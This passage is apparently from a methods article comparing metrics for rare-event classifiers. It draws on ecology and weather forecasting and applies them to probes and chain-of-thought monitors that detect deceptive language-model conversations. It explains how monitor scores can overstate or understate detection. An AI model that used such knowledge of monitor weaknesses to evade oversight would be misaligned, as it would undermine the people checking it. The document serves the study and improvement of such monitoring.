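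In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, two raters agree on 90 yes cases and disagree on the other ten, with each answering no on five. AC1 and the B-statistic are both about 0.89, while kappa is −0.05. If the no cases are the ones that matter, kappa is the better guide, because the raters never agree on a no case and the other two measures don't reflect that. Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, also object to using AC1 in place of kappa, because the two have different baselines and respond differently to prevalence.

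A proper adjustment has to reweight the examples. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) calls a metric prevalence-invariant if its score stays the same when the number of examples in any class changes but that class's error rates don't. Metrics without this property can be calibrated by weighting the classes equally before computing them. Calibrated kappa equals recall minus FPR, which is 0.89 for this probe at every prevalence. This answers the critics' question, but it removes all the information kappa gave about false alarms in deployment.

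### F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Two other metrics often appear where kappa might. Write TP for true positives, FP for false alarms, FN for misses and TN for correct negatives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the worked example, F1 is 180 / 1,189 = 0.151. F1 doesn't use TN, so adding a million honest conversations that trigger no alarm would leave it unchanged.

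The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the predicted and true labels, with each coded as 0 or 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the same probe, it is 0.271. Like kappa, it is 0 for chance performance and 1 for perfect performance. If a probe never fires, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

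Delgado and Tibau show that, for two classes, kappa is the harmonic mean of two quantities and MCC is the geometric mean of the same two. In the worked example the quantities are 0.899 and 0.082, almost the same as recall (0.90) and precision (0.083). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so kappa and F1 nearly coincide when positives are rare. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so precision dominates kappa and F1, while recall has more influence on MCC. When prevalence drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, this probe's kappa falls to about a ninth of its value, while its MCC falls only to about a third.

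This difference can change which probe ranks higher. Suppose another probe catches only 30 of the 100 deceptive conversations but raises only 100 false alarms.

| | Worked example | Quieter probe | Never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 | 0 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 23.1% | undefined |
| PABAK | 0.980 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Kappa | 0.150 | 0.260 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.151 | 0.261 | 0 |
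| MCC | 0.271 | 0.262 | 0 (by convention) |
| Recall × specificity | 0.891 | 0.300 | 0 |

Kappa and F1 are much higher for the quieter probe, while MCC is slightly higher for the original. Which probe is better can't be determined mathematically, because it depends on whether catching 60 more cases is worth 899 more false alarms.

Chicco and Jurman (2020), the best-known advocates of MCC, argue in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that MCC is high only when a classifier does well on both classes. In one of their examples, a classifier labels 90 of 91 sick patients correctly but all 9 healthy patients wrongly. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03. They also trained five classifiers to recognise colon cancer from gene activity in 62 patients. A nearest-neighbour method had the highest F1, with 92% recall and 52% specificity,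 while gradient boosting had the highest MCC, with 85% recall and 69% specificity.

But in both cases the positives are the majority. If the 9 healthy patients were the positive class, F1 for the same predictions would be zero. In Chicco and Jurman's example with few positives and many misses, F1 is 0.29 and MCC is 0.31, so both metrics reveal the poor performance. Their case against F1 is therefore much weaker for a probe whose target is rare. They made a bolder claim in their 2023 paper, *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*.

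MCC still depends on prevalence, although they also describe it as "unaffected by the unbalanced datasets issue". The probe in the worked example has an MCC of 0.89 on a balanced test set and 0.27 at 0.1% prevalence. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, stresses this dependence and notes that MCC's advocates have suggested recall minus FPR where imbalance is a concern. Foody also simulated a case in which a coin-tossing classifier got a fairly high MCC because the reference labels contained the same errors.

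A further criticism concerns what MCC rewards. It can be written as

MCC = (r − f) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that the second factor depends on the classifier's own decisions and grows as they become more lopsided. The factor is 0.88 for the quieter probe and 0.30 for the original, which is why the quieter probe nearly ties on MCC with a third of the recall. The paper prefers expected cost, which requires the user to specify how bad each kind of mistake is. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) traces the description of MCC as a "balanced measure" to unsupported edits by three anonymous Wikipedia contributors.

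Several different metrics are called F1. Opitz distinguishes two versions of "macro F1". One computes F1 for each class and averages the results. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the worked example, they come to 0.573 and 0.688. "Weighted F1", which weights each class by its frequency, comes to 0.994, while the rule that never fires gets a weighted F1 of 0.999. A high F1 reported for a rare concept may be high only because the average includes the common class.

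### Multiplying recall by specificity

Unlike kappa, the product of recall and specificity does not change with prevalence. In the worked example, it is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. The product is also the chance that the probe correctly classifies both a random positive and a random negative. A probe that always gives the same answer scores zero, because either its recall or its specificity is zero.

The product of recall and specificity penalizes uneven performance more than balanced accuracy does. A probe with 100% recall and 50% specificity has the same balanced accuracy as one with 75% of each, but their products are 0.50 and 0.56. However, the product has no fixed value for random flagging, since a detector that flags a random share t of everything gets t(1 − t), which can be as high as 0.25.

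OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) uses this product to score monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the metric, g-mean², as recall times specificity. The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product.

Some of these experiments need an adjusted measure of recall. The researchers insert a cue into a prompt, such as a hint that a particular answer is correct, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the cue influenced the answer. They can't label each response, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a workaround. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the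 cue and 20% without it. The cue accounts for at least 40 of every 60 hinted answers, or two thirds. A monitor should flag at least that share, so if it flags half of the hinted answers, its adjusted recall is 0.50 / 0.67 = 0.75. Values above 1 count as 1.

The metric uses two measurements of specificity, one on prompts without the cue and one on prompts where the cue was present but the model gave another answer. It multiplies adjusted recall by the geometric mean of the two, so a monitor can't score well just by not flagging prompts without the cue.

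*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that adjusted recall is an upper bound on the share of cue-caused answers that the monitor catches. In the example above, the monitor flagged half of all hinted answers. If the cue caused exactly two thirds of the hinted answers, the flagged half could include anywhere from none to all of the remaining third, so the monitor's true recall could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The paper therefore reports a second score based on the lower bound, to check whether an apparent improvement still holds.

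In such experiments, the researchers decide how often the cue appears, so a metric that ignores prevalence makes sense for comparing models. But like balanced accuracy, it is a poor guide to how much review work an alarm would create.

### Kappa between labellers

Kappa is easier to justify for measuring agreement between two raters, which is what Cohen designed it for, than for scoring a probe against trusted labels. Shankar and Bangdiwala distinguish validity, which is agreement with a gold standard, from reliability, which is agreement between raters when no gold standard exists. Scoring a probe against trusted labels measures validity. Misses and false alarms then have different meanings, and recall and FPR measure them separately. Kappa treats the two raters symmetrically, so swapping the numbers of misses and false alarms leaves it unchanged. That suits two people, or two language models,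 labelling the same transcripts when there is no reason to trust one's labels over the other's.

Rarity lowers kappa in this setting too. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a case in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the agreements were "yes" and one was "no", and 0.77 after the researchers rebalanced the agreements to 27 and 26.

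Bland warns that kappa will almost always be small when one of two categories is rare, however good the agreement, and gives a formula for kappa when two observers are each right with the same probability. If both are right 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent, kappa is 0.96 when half the cases are positive and 0.09 when 0.1% are. The low kappa reflects a real problem for anyone using these labels to test a probe, because at 0.1% prevalence about ten of every eleven "positive" labels from either observer are wrong.

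Cicchetti and Feinstein addressed the paradoxes by reporting agreement on positives and agreement on negatives separately. Agreement on positives is twice the number of cases that both raters call positive, divided by the total number of positive labels they give. This is the same as F1 with one rater's labels treated as the probe's predictions and the other's as the truth. For the two observers above, agreement on positives is about 0.10 and agreement on negatives is 0.99. High values wouldn't prove the labels right, since two language models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

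## What did ecologists learn from scoring models of rare species?

Ecologists have argued for more than twenty years about how to evaluate predictions of rare things, because many of the species they most want to protect live in very few places. They make these predictions with species distribution models, which relate records of a species to environmental data such as climate (Liu, White and Newell, 2009, *Measuring the accuracy of species distribution models*). A model gives each site a score, and a threshold turns the scores into a map of where the species is predicted to occur.

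A site on the map corresponds to a conversation, and its climate and terrain correspond to the activations. A site where surveyors found the species (a presence) is a positive, and one where they did not (an absence) is a negative. If a plant grows at 1% of sites, a map that shows it nowhere is 99% accurate. The records are also sparse, and many come from museums and herbaria, which keep what collectors found but rarely note where they searched and found nothing.

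### From prediction success to the true skill statistic

Ecologists used to report accuracy under the name "prediction success". In *Evaluating presence-absence models in ecology* (2001), Manel, Williams and Ormerod fitted a logistic regression for each of 34 families of aquatic invertebrates in 180 Himalayan streams. Prediction success changed systematically with how common the family was. They called many published evaluations "inherently misleading" and recommended Cohen's kappa instead. AUROC did not vary with prevalence in their data, but it closely tracked kappa, which was much easier to compute.

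The ecologists also used the ROC curve to choose the threshold that best identified both presences and absences, and on test data the models then predicted the scarcer animals in too many streams. This method gives all the presences together the same weight as all the absences together, so when there are few presences, correctly identifying one more can justify many false alarms.

Kappa lost favour within a few years. Allouche, Tsoar and Kadmon (2006), in *Assessing the accuracy of species distribution models*, showed that kappa rises and then falls as a species becomes more common, even if the model's recall and specificity stay the same. They proposed replacing it with Peirce's measure from 1884, now called the true skill statistic:

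TSS = recall + specificity − 1 = recall − FPR

Random predictions have a TSS of 0 and perfect ones have a TSS of 1. TSS is twice balanced accuracy minus 1 (2 × 0.945 − 1 = 0.89 for the probe in the worked example), so the two metrics always rank probes the same way. Liu and colleagues point out that medical researchers call it Youden's J.

Allouche and colleagues then compared the two metrics on models of 128 woody plant species in Israel. Kappa rose and fell as their theory predicted. TSS was supposed to be unaffected by prevalence, but it declined steadily from rarer to more common species. They attributed the decline to a real ecological effect, noting that AUROC, which was known not to depend on prevalence, showed a similar pattern. One plausible mechanism is that rare plants often need distinctive conditions, which makes them easier to predict.

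### No elephants in Antarctica

That supporting argument soon looked weaker. Lobo, Jiménez-Valverde and Real (2008) gave five reasons not to use AUROC, which ecologists usually call AUC, for distribution models. Some apply in any field, but the one they considered most important concerns the borders of the map. An ecologist who models a mountain plant can include the surrounding lowlands or leave them out. Even a bad model will correctly predict that the plant is absent from the lowlands, so including them raises specificity and AUROC without improving predictions in the mountains. Ecologists now call this the "there are no elephants in Antarctica" effect.

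The size of the effect follows from the definition of AUROC as the share of positive-negative pairs that a model puts in the right order. If the negatives are of two kinds, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how many negatives belong to it. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.80 on hard negatives and 1.00 on easy ones. When 90% of the negatives are easy, its overall AUROC is

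0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.98

The table shows this model's results as easy negatives are added to a test set of 100 positives and 1,000 hard negatives. The threshold stays fixed at the point where the model flags 46 of the positives and 100 of the hard negatives, which is typical for an AUROC of 0.80.

| Easy negatives added | Share that is easy | AUROC | FPR | TSS | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
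| 0 | 0% | 0.80 | 10% | 0.36 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.90 | 5% | 0.41 | 32% |
| 9,000 | 90% | 0.98 | 1% | 0.45 | 32% |
| 99,000 | 99% | 0.998 | 0.1% | 0.46 | 32% |

The model raises the same 146 alarms in every row, and its precision stays at 32%, because the easy negatives never trigger an alarm. Recall at 1% FPR, which looks like a stricter test than AUROC, rises too. A model like this would catch about 13% of positives at 1% FPR on the hard negatives alone, and adding 9,000 easy negatives raises that to 46%.

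A rare species is absent from more of the map, and more of that land is likely to be unlike anywhere the species lives. Lobo and colleagues think this is probably why rare species seem to be "better predicted" than widespread ones. If they are right, AUROC and TSS declined together in the Israeli data because both have the same weakness, and their agreement is little evidence about the plants themselves. The Israeli comparison can't separate the two explanations, because a plant with narrow needs also leaves more absences that are easy to predict.

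Jiménez-Valverde, one of the three critics, has continued to work on the problem. His *Insights into the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2012) used simulated data to examine how AUROC relates to a model's recall and specificity once someone applies a threshold. *The environmental representativeness effect in species distribution model evaluation without absence data* (2026) uses a simulation to isolate the effect of the mix of sites. He created three landscapes of 100,000 sites and placed the species at each site with a probability equal to the model's score. The predictions were perfectly calibrated in all three landscapes, so about 30% of the sites that scored 0.3 had the species.

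| Landscape | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mostly very good and very poor sites | 0.930 |
| Mostly middling sites | 0.716 |
| Half very poor sites, the rest spread evenly | 0.909 |

The relationship between score and species is identical in each row, so the whole gap of 0.21 comes from differences in the sites. Jiménez-Valverde proposes a "uniform" AUROC, which reweights the sites so that every range of scores counts equally. This made results comparable across the three landscapes. Without confirmed absences, however, it needed at least 100 presences and 10,000 other sites to be reliable, and many rare species don't have 100 records.

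Adding easy negatives to a test set is even easier for a probe researcher than for an ecologist. For a deception probe, hard negatives might include honest mistakes, fiction and games that involve bluffing, while easy ones might include recipes and unit conversions. But an ecologist chooses the area to map, whereas a deployed probe has to monitor whatever traffic arrives. If 90% of that traffic is easy, 0.98 is the correct AUROC for it. That figure is misleading when someone compares it with a score from a harder test set, or expects it to hold for a product whose users mostly write fiction. Reporting a separate FPR for each kind of negative avoids both mistakes, and anyone who knows the mix of negatives in deployment can combine the rates.

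Ecologists also have to account for geography, because neighbouring sites tend to resemble each other. If they split the sites at random, the test sites will be close copies of the training sites and the score will be too high. Ecologists have special procedures for this, and Lobo and colleagues recommend looking at where on the map the errors cluster. Conversations have no location, so the nearest equivalent for probes is a set of test prompts written from one template, which should all go on the same side of the split.

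### Why TSS barely registers false alarms

Each miss lowers TSS by 1 divided by the number of positives, and each false alarm lowers it by 1 divided by the number of negatives. One miss in the worked example therefore counts as much as 999 false alarms, as it does with balanced accuracy. Removing every false alarm would raise the probe's TSS from 0.89 to 0.90, the same gain as catching one more deceptive conversation. Multiplying the false alarms by ten, to 9,990, would lower TSS only to 0.80 but would cut precision from 8.3% to 0.9%.

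In *Without quality presence-absence data, discrimination metrics such as TSS can be misleading*, Leroy, Delsol and colleagues (2018) use the example of a species that occupies 1% of a map. The first model finds every presence, but 75% of the range it predicts is wrong. The second predicts no false range but misses 15% of the presences. TSS is 0.97 for the first model and 0.85 for the second. They prefer F1, which ecologists call the Sørensen index. It is 0.40 for the first model and 0.92 for the second.

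They also claim that TSS depends on prevalence, which seems to contradict the formula. Somodi, Lepesi and Botta-Dukát (2017) had already re-examined the question in *Prevalence dependence in model goodness measures with special emphasis on true skill statistics*. They found that the simulation by Allouche and colleagues was bound to show no dependence on prevalence, because it held recall and specificity fixed. For example, it set them at 80% each or at 70% and 90%, which gives a TSS of 0.6 at every prevalence. Somodi and colleagues still accepted that TSS is independent of prevalence in an idealised case, where the species occupies all suitable sites and no others and the threshold is set in advance.

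The researchers disagree because they define equally good models differently. Allouche's and Somodi's groups hold recall and FPR fixed, while Leroy and colleagues hold recall and precision fixed. The table applies both assumptions to a model with 70% recall. At 25% prevalence, an FPR of 10% and a precision of 70% describe the same model, so the rows start from the same scores.

| Prevalence | TSS, FPR fixed at 10% | F1, FPR fixed at 10% | TSS, precision fixed at 70% | F1, precision fixed at 70% |
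|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Leroy and colleagues supported their claim by simulating species that occupied between 1% and 60% of a map of 100,000 cells. F1 stayed level, while TSS was higher for rarer species whenever the model predicted too large a range. But F1 depends only on precision and recall, and they had fixed both, so their test is as circular as the one Somodi and colleagues criticised.

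The right assumption for a probe depends on the extra negatives that make the concept rarer. If they resemble the existing ones, the FPR stays the same and precision falls, but if they are so easy that they never trigger an alarm, precision stays the same and the FPR falls. Real traffic will usually be in between, so it isn't safe to assume that either metric will hold at a different prevalence without measuring the false alarms again.

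Some researchers regard the heavy weight on misses as a strength. Ebert and Milne (2021), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast-verification*, write about avalanches and tornadoes, and argue that TSS is the only proper skill score for forecasting them. In their view, a score should give no credit for luck, should judge forecasts against the events that happened, and should penalise a missed disaster more than a false warning. They compare two forecasts with the same numbers of correct predictions and errors:

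| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Kappa | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Forecast B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Kappa can't tell them apart, while TSS favours the forecast with fewer misses. (The comparison is a little unfair to B, which faced ten events where A faced six.)

Ebert and Milne are right that a missed disaster usually matters more than a false alarm, and the same is true of a missed plan to cause harm. But TSS doesn't measure how much more. The ratio of 999 to 1 in the worked example comes entirely from the prevalence. If deception became ten times rarer, one miss would count as much as 9,999 false alarms, even if the harm from a miss and the time needed to review an alarm stayed the same. For common events, a false alarm would count more than a miss, which Ebert and Milne acknowledge would be a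 liability.

### The best of many thresholds

Most ecologists who report TSS try many thresholds and report the highest value. Somodi and colleagues found that this makes the reported TSS depend on prevalence even in their idealised case. The highest value comes partly from the model's skill and partly from luck in the sample, and luck matters more when there are few positives. With five positives, each one that happens to score above the threshold adds 0.2 to TSS.

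Ecologists simulated four models of different quality on samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sites, with the species present at 5% to 95% of the sites in each sample. For each combination, they took the highest true skill statistic (TSS) across 19 thresholds and averaged it over 1,000 repetitions. In samples of 100 sites, this average was highest when the species was very rare or very common. Prevalence alone changed it by almost 0.2, even for good models. Published studies had treated TSS differences of 0.06, and in one case 0.001, as evidence that one model was better. With 1,000 sites and 50 presences, only the worst model was still affected, and with 10,000 sites and 500 presences the bias disappeared.

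A scorer with no skill has a true TSS of zero at every threshold. But if the test set has five positives and a very large number of negatives, the scorer's best TSS over all thresholds will average about 0.25. Even with 100 positives, this bias is about 0.06.

Probe researchers can run into this whenever they choose a threshold on the same data they use to report the score, whether they maximise TSS, kappa or F1. Choosing the best of many layers or pooling rules has a similar effect, because each extra option is another chance of a high score by luck. Researchers can avoid this by making the choice on one set of examples and reporting the score on another, but that is hard with only a few dozen positives to divide. Somodi and colleagues note that their bias doesn't affect comparisons between models of one species on one dataset, because the prevalence is the same for each model. A best-threshold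 score can therefore still help to choose between two probes on a shared test set, although with few positives the difference between them may be due to chance.

### Absences that nobody confirmed

A botanist who finds an orchid at a site knows it grows there, but one who finds none may have come in the wrong month or overlooked it. When ecologists have only presence records, many of them pick random sites from the map and treat them as absences. They call these sites pseudo-absences or background points, and some of them will contain the species. If a model correctly predicts the species at one of those sites, the test counts the prediction as wrong, an error that Leroy and colleagues call a "false false positive."

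Probe researchers do the same when they label an entire sample of ordinary traffic negative. Suppose a test set contains 100 confirmed deceptive conversations and 100,000 unreviewed ones, of which 100 are also deceptive. The table compares two probes, each with 90% recall.

| | Probe with a true FPR of 1% | Probe with a true FPR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed positives flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Hidden positives flagged | 90 | 90 |
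| Honest conversations flagged | 999 | 10 |
| FPR according to the test | 1.09% | 0.10% |
| Precision according to the test | 7.6% | 47% |
| True precision on this set | 15% | 95% |

The error in the FPR is negligible for the weaker probe. For the stronger one, the test overstates the FPR tenfold, because nine of every ten apparent false alarms are correct. AUROC barely changes. A confirmed positive will outscore a hidden one only about half the time, so a perfect probe could reach at most 0.9995 here, which is 1 minus half the share of hidden positives. TSS is almost as robust, because false alarms have little effect on it, whether real or apparent. The errors are largest in precision and F1, the metrics that Leroy and colleagues prefer.

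Reviewing the flagged "negatives" corrects much of the error and takes fairly little work, since the stronger probe flags only 100 of the 100,000. It doesn't correct recall, because positives that both the reviewers and the probe missed stay among the negatives. If the confirmed positives are the more obvious ones, the measured recall will be too high.

The opposite mistake can lower TSS sharply. Somodi and colleagues consider "fallacious presences", where surveyors record a species at a site that doesn't suit it, perhaps because a few individuals have strayed there. If this happens at a fixed share of unsuitable sites, the false records can outnumber the real ones when the species is rare. If labellers marked 0.1% of the honest conversations in the worked example as deceptive, they would add about 100 mislabelled conversations to the 100 deceptive ones. A perfect probe would then appear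 to catch only half of the deceptive conversations, and its TSS would be 0.50. If 10% of conversations were deceptive, the same error rate would lower its TSS only to 0.99.

Leroy and colleagues found that no metric they tested was reliable when the share of presences in the sample differed from the share on the map, as it nearly always does with pseudo-absences. The metrics they tested included F1 and a version of it designed for such data. Correcting for the difference requires the true prevalence, which ecologists seldom know. They therefore mainly recommend collecting better absence data, and they call the search for an ideal metric "futile" without it. Probe researchers are often in a better position, because a company can draw a random sample of its traffic and have people or models label it. For deception, those labels may still be unreliable, since, as Smith and colleagues argued,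 even a careful reader may be unable to tell whether a model was deceptive.

Ecologists have another difficulty with absences that doesn't apply to AI probes. They may want to map a species' actual range, where it lives now, or its potential range, where it could live. If a map predicts the species in a suitable valley it hasn't reached, the prediction is a false alarm for actual range but correct for potential range. A deception probe is meant to detect only actual deception, so a conversation where deception was possible but didn't happen is a negative.

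### Replacements for TSS

Wunderlich, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Two alternative evaluation metrics to replace the true skill statistic*, looked to weather forecasting for something better. They argue that TSS becomes almost the same as recall when prevalence is below about 2.5%, and they propose two scores that meteorologists use for rare events. One is the odds ratio skill score:

ORSS = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / (TP × TN + FP × FN)

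The other is the symmetric extremal dependence index, which meteorologists designed so that it would remain informative as events become very rare. With r for recall and f for the FPR, it is

SEDI = [ln f − ln r − ln(1 − f) + ln(1 − r)] / [ln f + ln r + ln(1 − f) + ln(1 − r)]

The logarithms make SEDI respond to the ratio between two small FPRs, such as 0.1% and 0.01%, while TSS responds only to their difference. SEDI and ORSS are both 0 for random predictions and 1 for perfect ones. Wunderlich and colleagues compared them with TSS in eight invented scenarios. They concluded that SEDI is the best choice for most models without confirmed absences, and that ORSS is an alternative where absences are reliable or both kinds of error must count equally.

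SEDI's advantage over TSS is small in practice. In one pair of scenarios, with 200 presences on a map of nearly 10,000 cells, tripling the false alarms lowered TSS by 0.002 and SEDI by 0.004. The table shows how the scores change with FPR if the probe in the worked example keeps its 90% recall.

| FPR | False alarms | Precision | TSS | ORSS | SEDI | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 0.9% | 0.800 | 0.976 | 0.912 | 0.018 |
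| 1% | 999 | 8.3% | 0.890 | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.151 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | 0.899 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.621 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.900 |

Between the second row and the last, the reviewers' workload falls from about twelve alarms per real case to about one, but SEDI rises by only 0.015. SEDI can't reflect much of this change because it depends only on recall and FPR, and the same FPR can mean a light or an impossible workload depending on the prevalence.

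ORSS has a worse defect. Ebert and Milne point out that it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever a forecaster makes no false alarms, however many events the forecaster misses. A probe that caught one deceptive conversation in a hundred and raised no false alarms would get a perfect score. Wunderlich and colleagues criticize TSS for falling close to zero for some models they consider useful. One of these models correctly predicts absence almost everywhere but finds only one of 49 presences, and it has a TSS of 0.02 and an ORSS of 0.99. For anyone looking for a rare danger, TSS is the better guide to how useful such a model is.

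In *The area under the precision-recall curve as a performance metric for rare binary events*, Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019) chose a metric, AUPRC, that leaves out correct negatives. They simulated species at three levels of prevalence and found that extending the map beyond each species' range changed AUROC but not AUPRC. Land that never triggers an alarm can't affect precision or recall, which is also why precision stayed constant in the easy-negatives table. They also found AUPRC and precision useful for judging how well a model could guide searches for new populations. That task is much like a safety team's, since both involve choosing a few cases to investigate. But Sofaer and colleagues warn that no single metric captures every aspect of performance, and that AUPRC doesn't provide an absolute scale for comparing datasets.

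### The Boyce index

Another approach does without absences. The Boyce index needs only a set of known presences and the model's scores for the whole map. Hirzel, Le Lay and colleagues (2006) describe how it works in *Evaluating the ability of habitat suitability models to predict species presences*:

1. Divide the range of scores into classes, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
2. For each class, find the share of known presences that fall into it (P) and the share of the map that falls into it (E).
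3. Divide P by E. A ratio of 3 means that the class contains three times as many presences as it would if they were scattered at random.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the ratio and the score. It is 1 if the ratio rises with every step up in score, about 0 if there is no trend, and negative if the species tends to occur where the model gives low scores.

The result depends on where the classes begin and end, so Hirzel and colleagues replaced the classes with a window that slides along the scores. They tested this "continuous" version on 114 plant species in 539 plots in the Swiss Alps. Botanists had listed every plant in each plot, so the absences were trustworthy. Across species, the index correlated well with AUROC (0.80), but the two metrics often led to different conclusions about whether a model was any good. The median AUROC was 0.88, which most readers would take as a success,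 while the median Boyce index was −0.07.

| Species | AUROC | Continuous Boyce index |
|---|---|---|
| *Lathyrus pratensis* | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| *Alchemilla xanthochlora* | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| *Gypsophila repens* | 0.78 | −0.40 |

Hirzel and colleagues explain that when presences are scarce, a model can have a decent AUROC because it predicts absences well, but this doesn't raise its Boyce index. Noise may also explain part of the gap between the two measures, because some species in the study occurred in only ten plots. That left two presences in each of the five test groups, far too few to trace a curve.

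In Jiménez-Valverde's three simulated landscapes, the Boyce index stayed at its expected value of 1, apart from some loss of accuracy in small samples, while AUROC varied. A smoothed version of the index worked better than the sliding-window version when there were few presences. He still does not recommend the index outright, because another study found contradictory results.

To score a probe, the index would need some confirmed positives and a random sample of unlabelled traffic, which a safety team often has. The ratios are more informative than the final correlation, which could be 1 whether the highest class contained twice as many positives as chance or two thousand times as many. If the confirmed positives are typical, multiplying a class's ratio by the prevalence gives the share of conversations in that class that are positive. Suppose the highest class contains 40% of the known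 deceptive conversations and 1% of all traffic. Its ratio is 40, so at a prevalence of 0.1%, about 4% of its conversations are deceptive, and a reviewer would read about 25 to find one.

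## Does AUROC still mean something when positives are rare?

Ecologists objected to AUROC mainly because it depends on which sites are on the map. The usual complaint in machine learning is that it looks too good when positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to metrics, warns that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance, because many false alarms may still be a small share of the negatives. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects it for the same reason in a setting where most alarms need to be correct. These warnings are right that an AUROC of 0.98 doesn't guarantee few false alarms. But AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, and rarity alone doesn't change the ranking.

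### The area as a share of pairs

Suppose a probe gives three deceptive conversations scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest ones scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. We draw the ROC curve by lowering the threshold from above the highest score. Each deceptive conversation the threshold passes moves the curve up by a third, and each honest one moves it right by a quarter. The area under the curve consists of four columns, one for each honest conversation. Each column's height is the share of deceptive conversations that score higher than that honest one.

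| Honest conversation's score | Deceptive conversations that score higher |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 |

The average height is 0.75, so the area is 0.75. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since the deceptive conversation has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs.

*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) has a short proof for continuous scores. At an FPR of u, the threshold is the score that a share u of the negatives exceed, and recall is the chance that a random positive exceeds it too. Averaging over every u from 0 to 1 is the same as setting the threshold at the score of a random negative. Therefore

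AUROC = ∫₀¹ recall(u) du = P(a random positive outscores a random negative)

If we copy each honest conversation 1,000 times, prevalence drops from 43% to 0.07%. Each column splits into 1,000 thinner ones of the same height, and 9,000 of 12,000 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is still 0.75. However, precision at a threshold of 0.6 falls from 67% to 0.2%.

Another way to calculate AUROC makes its link to the workload clearer. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUROC equals one minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn. An AUROC of 0.98 therefore means that, on average, 2% of negatives outscore a positive. That is two negatives in a test set with 100, but 1,998 honest conversations in the worked example.

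### When the mix isn't the only thing that changes

When prevalence changes, AUROC stays the same only if the scores within each class keep their distribution. Statisticians call a change that meets this condition "label shift". *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that label shift is a reasonable assumption in many clinical settings, where a disease produces the symptoms and only its frequency varies between populations. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation and a real case to show that the ROC curve is robust to imbalance.

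AUROC stays the same as positives become rarer if the distribution of scores within each class doesn't change. This might hold for a probe for harmful requests if fewer users made such requests but those who did still wrote them in the same way. It is less likely to hold for a deception probe, because whatever makes deception rarer may also change the deception that remains. Suppose half of a model's deceptive conversations are blatant, with an AUROC of 0.99 against honest ones, and half are subtle, with an AUROC of 0.80. The overall AUROC is 0.895. If safety training then removes 90% of the blatant cases but none of the subtle ones, AUROC falls to 0.82, although the probe's scores for the remaining conversations haven't changed. The negatives can change too, and adding easy ones raises AUROC.

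Scores can also change while prevalence stays the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a language model feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. Translating the prompts into French lowered the feature's AUROC to 0.64.

### What the average hides

AUROC is recall averaged over every FPR from 0 to 100%, and a safety monitor may only ever operate below 1%. To see how much this matters, suppose that the scores of positives and negatives both follow bell curves with the same spread, and that their means are d standard deviations apart. Then

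AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

recall at an FPR of f = Φ(d − z_f)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z_f is the point with a share f of the curve above it, which is 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. The √2 appears because the difference between two random scores varies more than either score does. An AUROC of 0.98 requires d = 2.90. Recall is then Φ(0.58) = 72% at 1% FPR and Φ(−0.19) = 43% at 0.1% FPR.

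| AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
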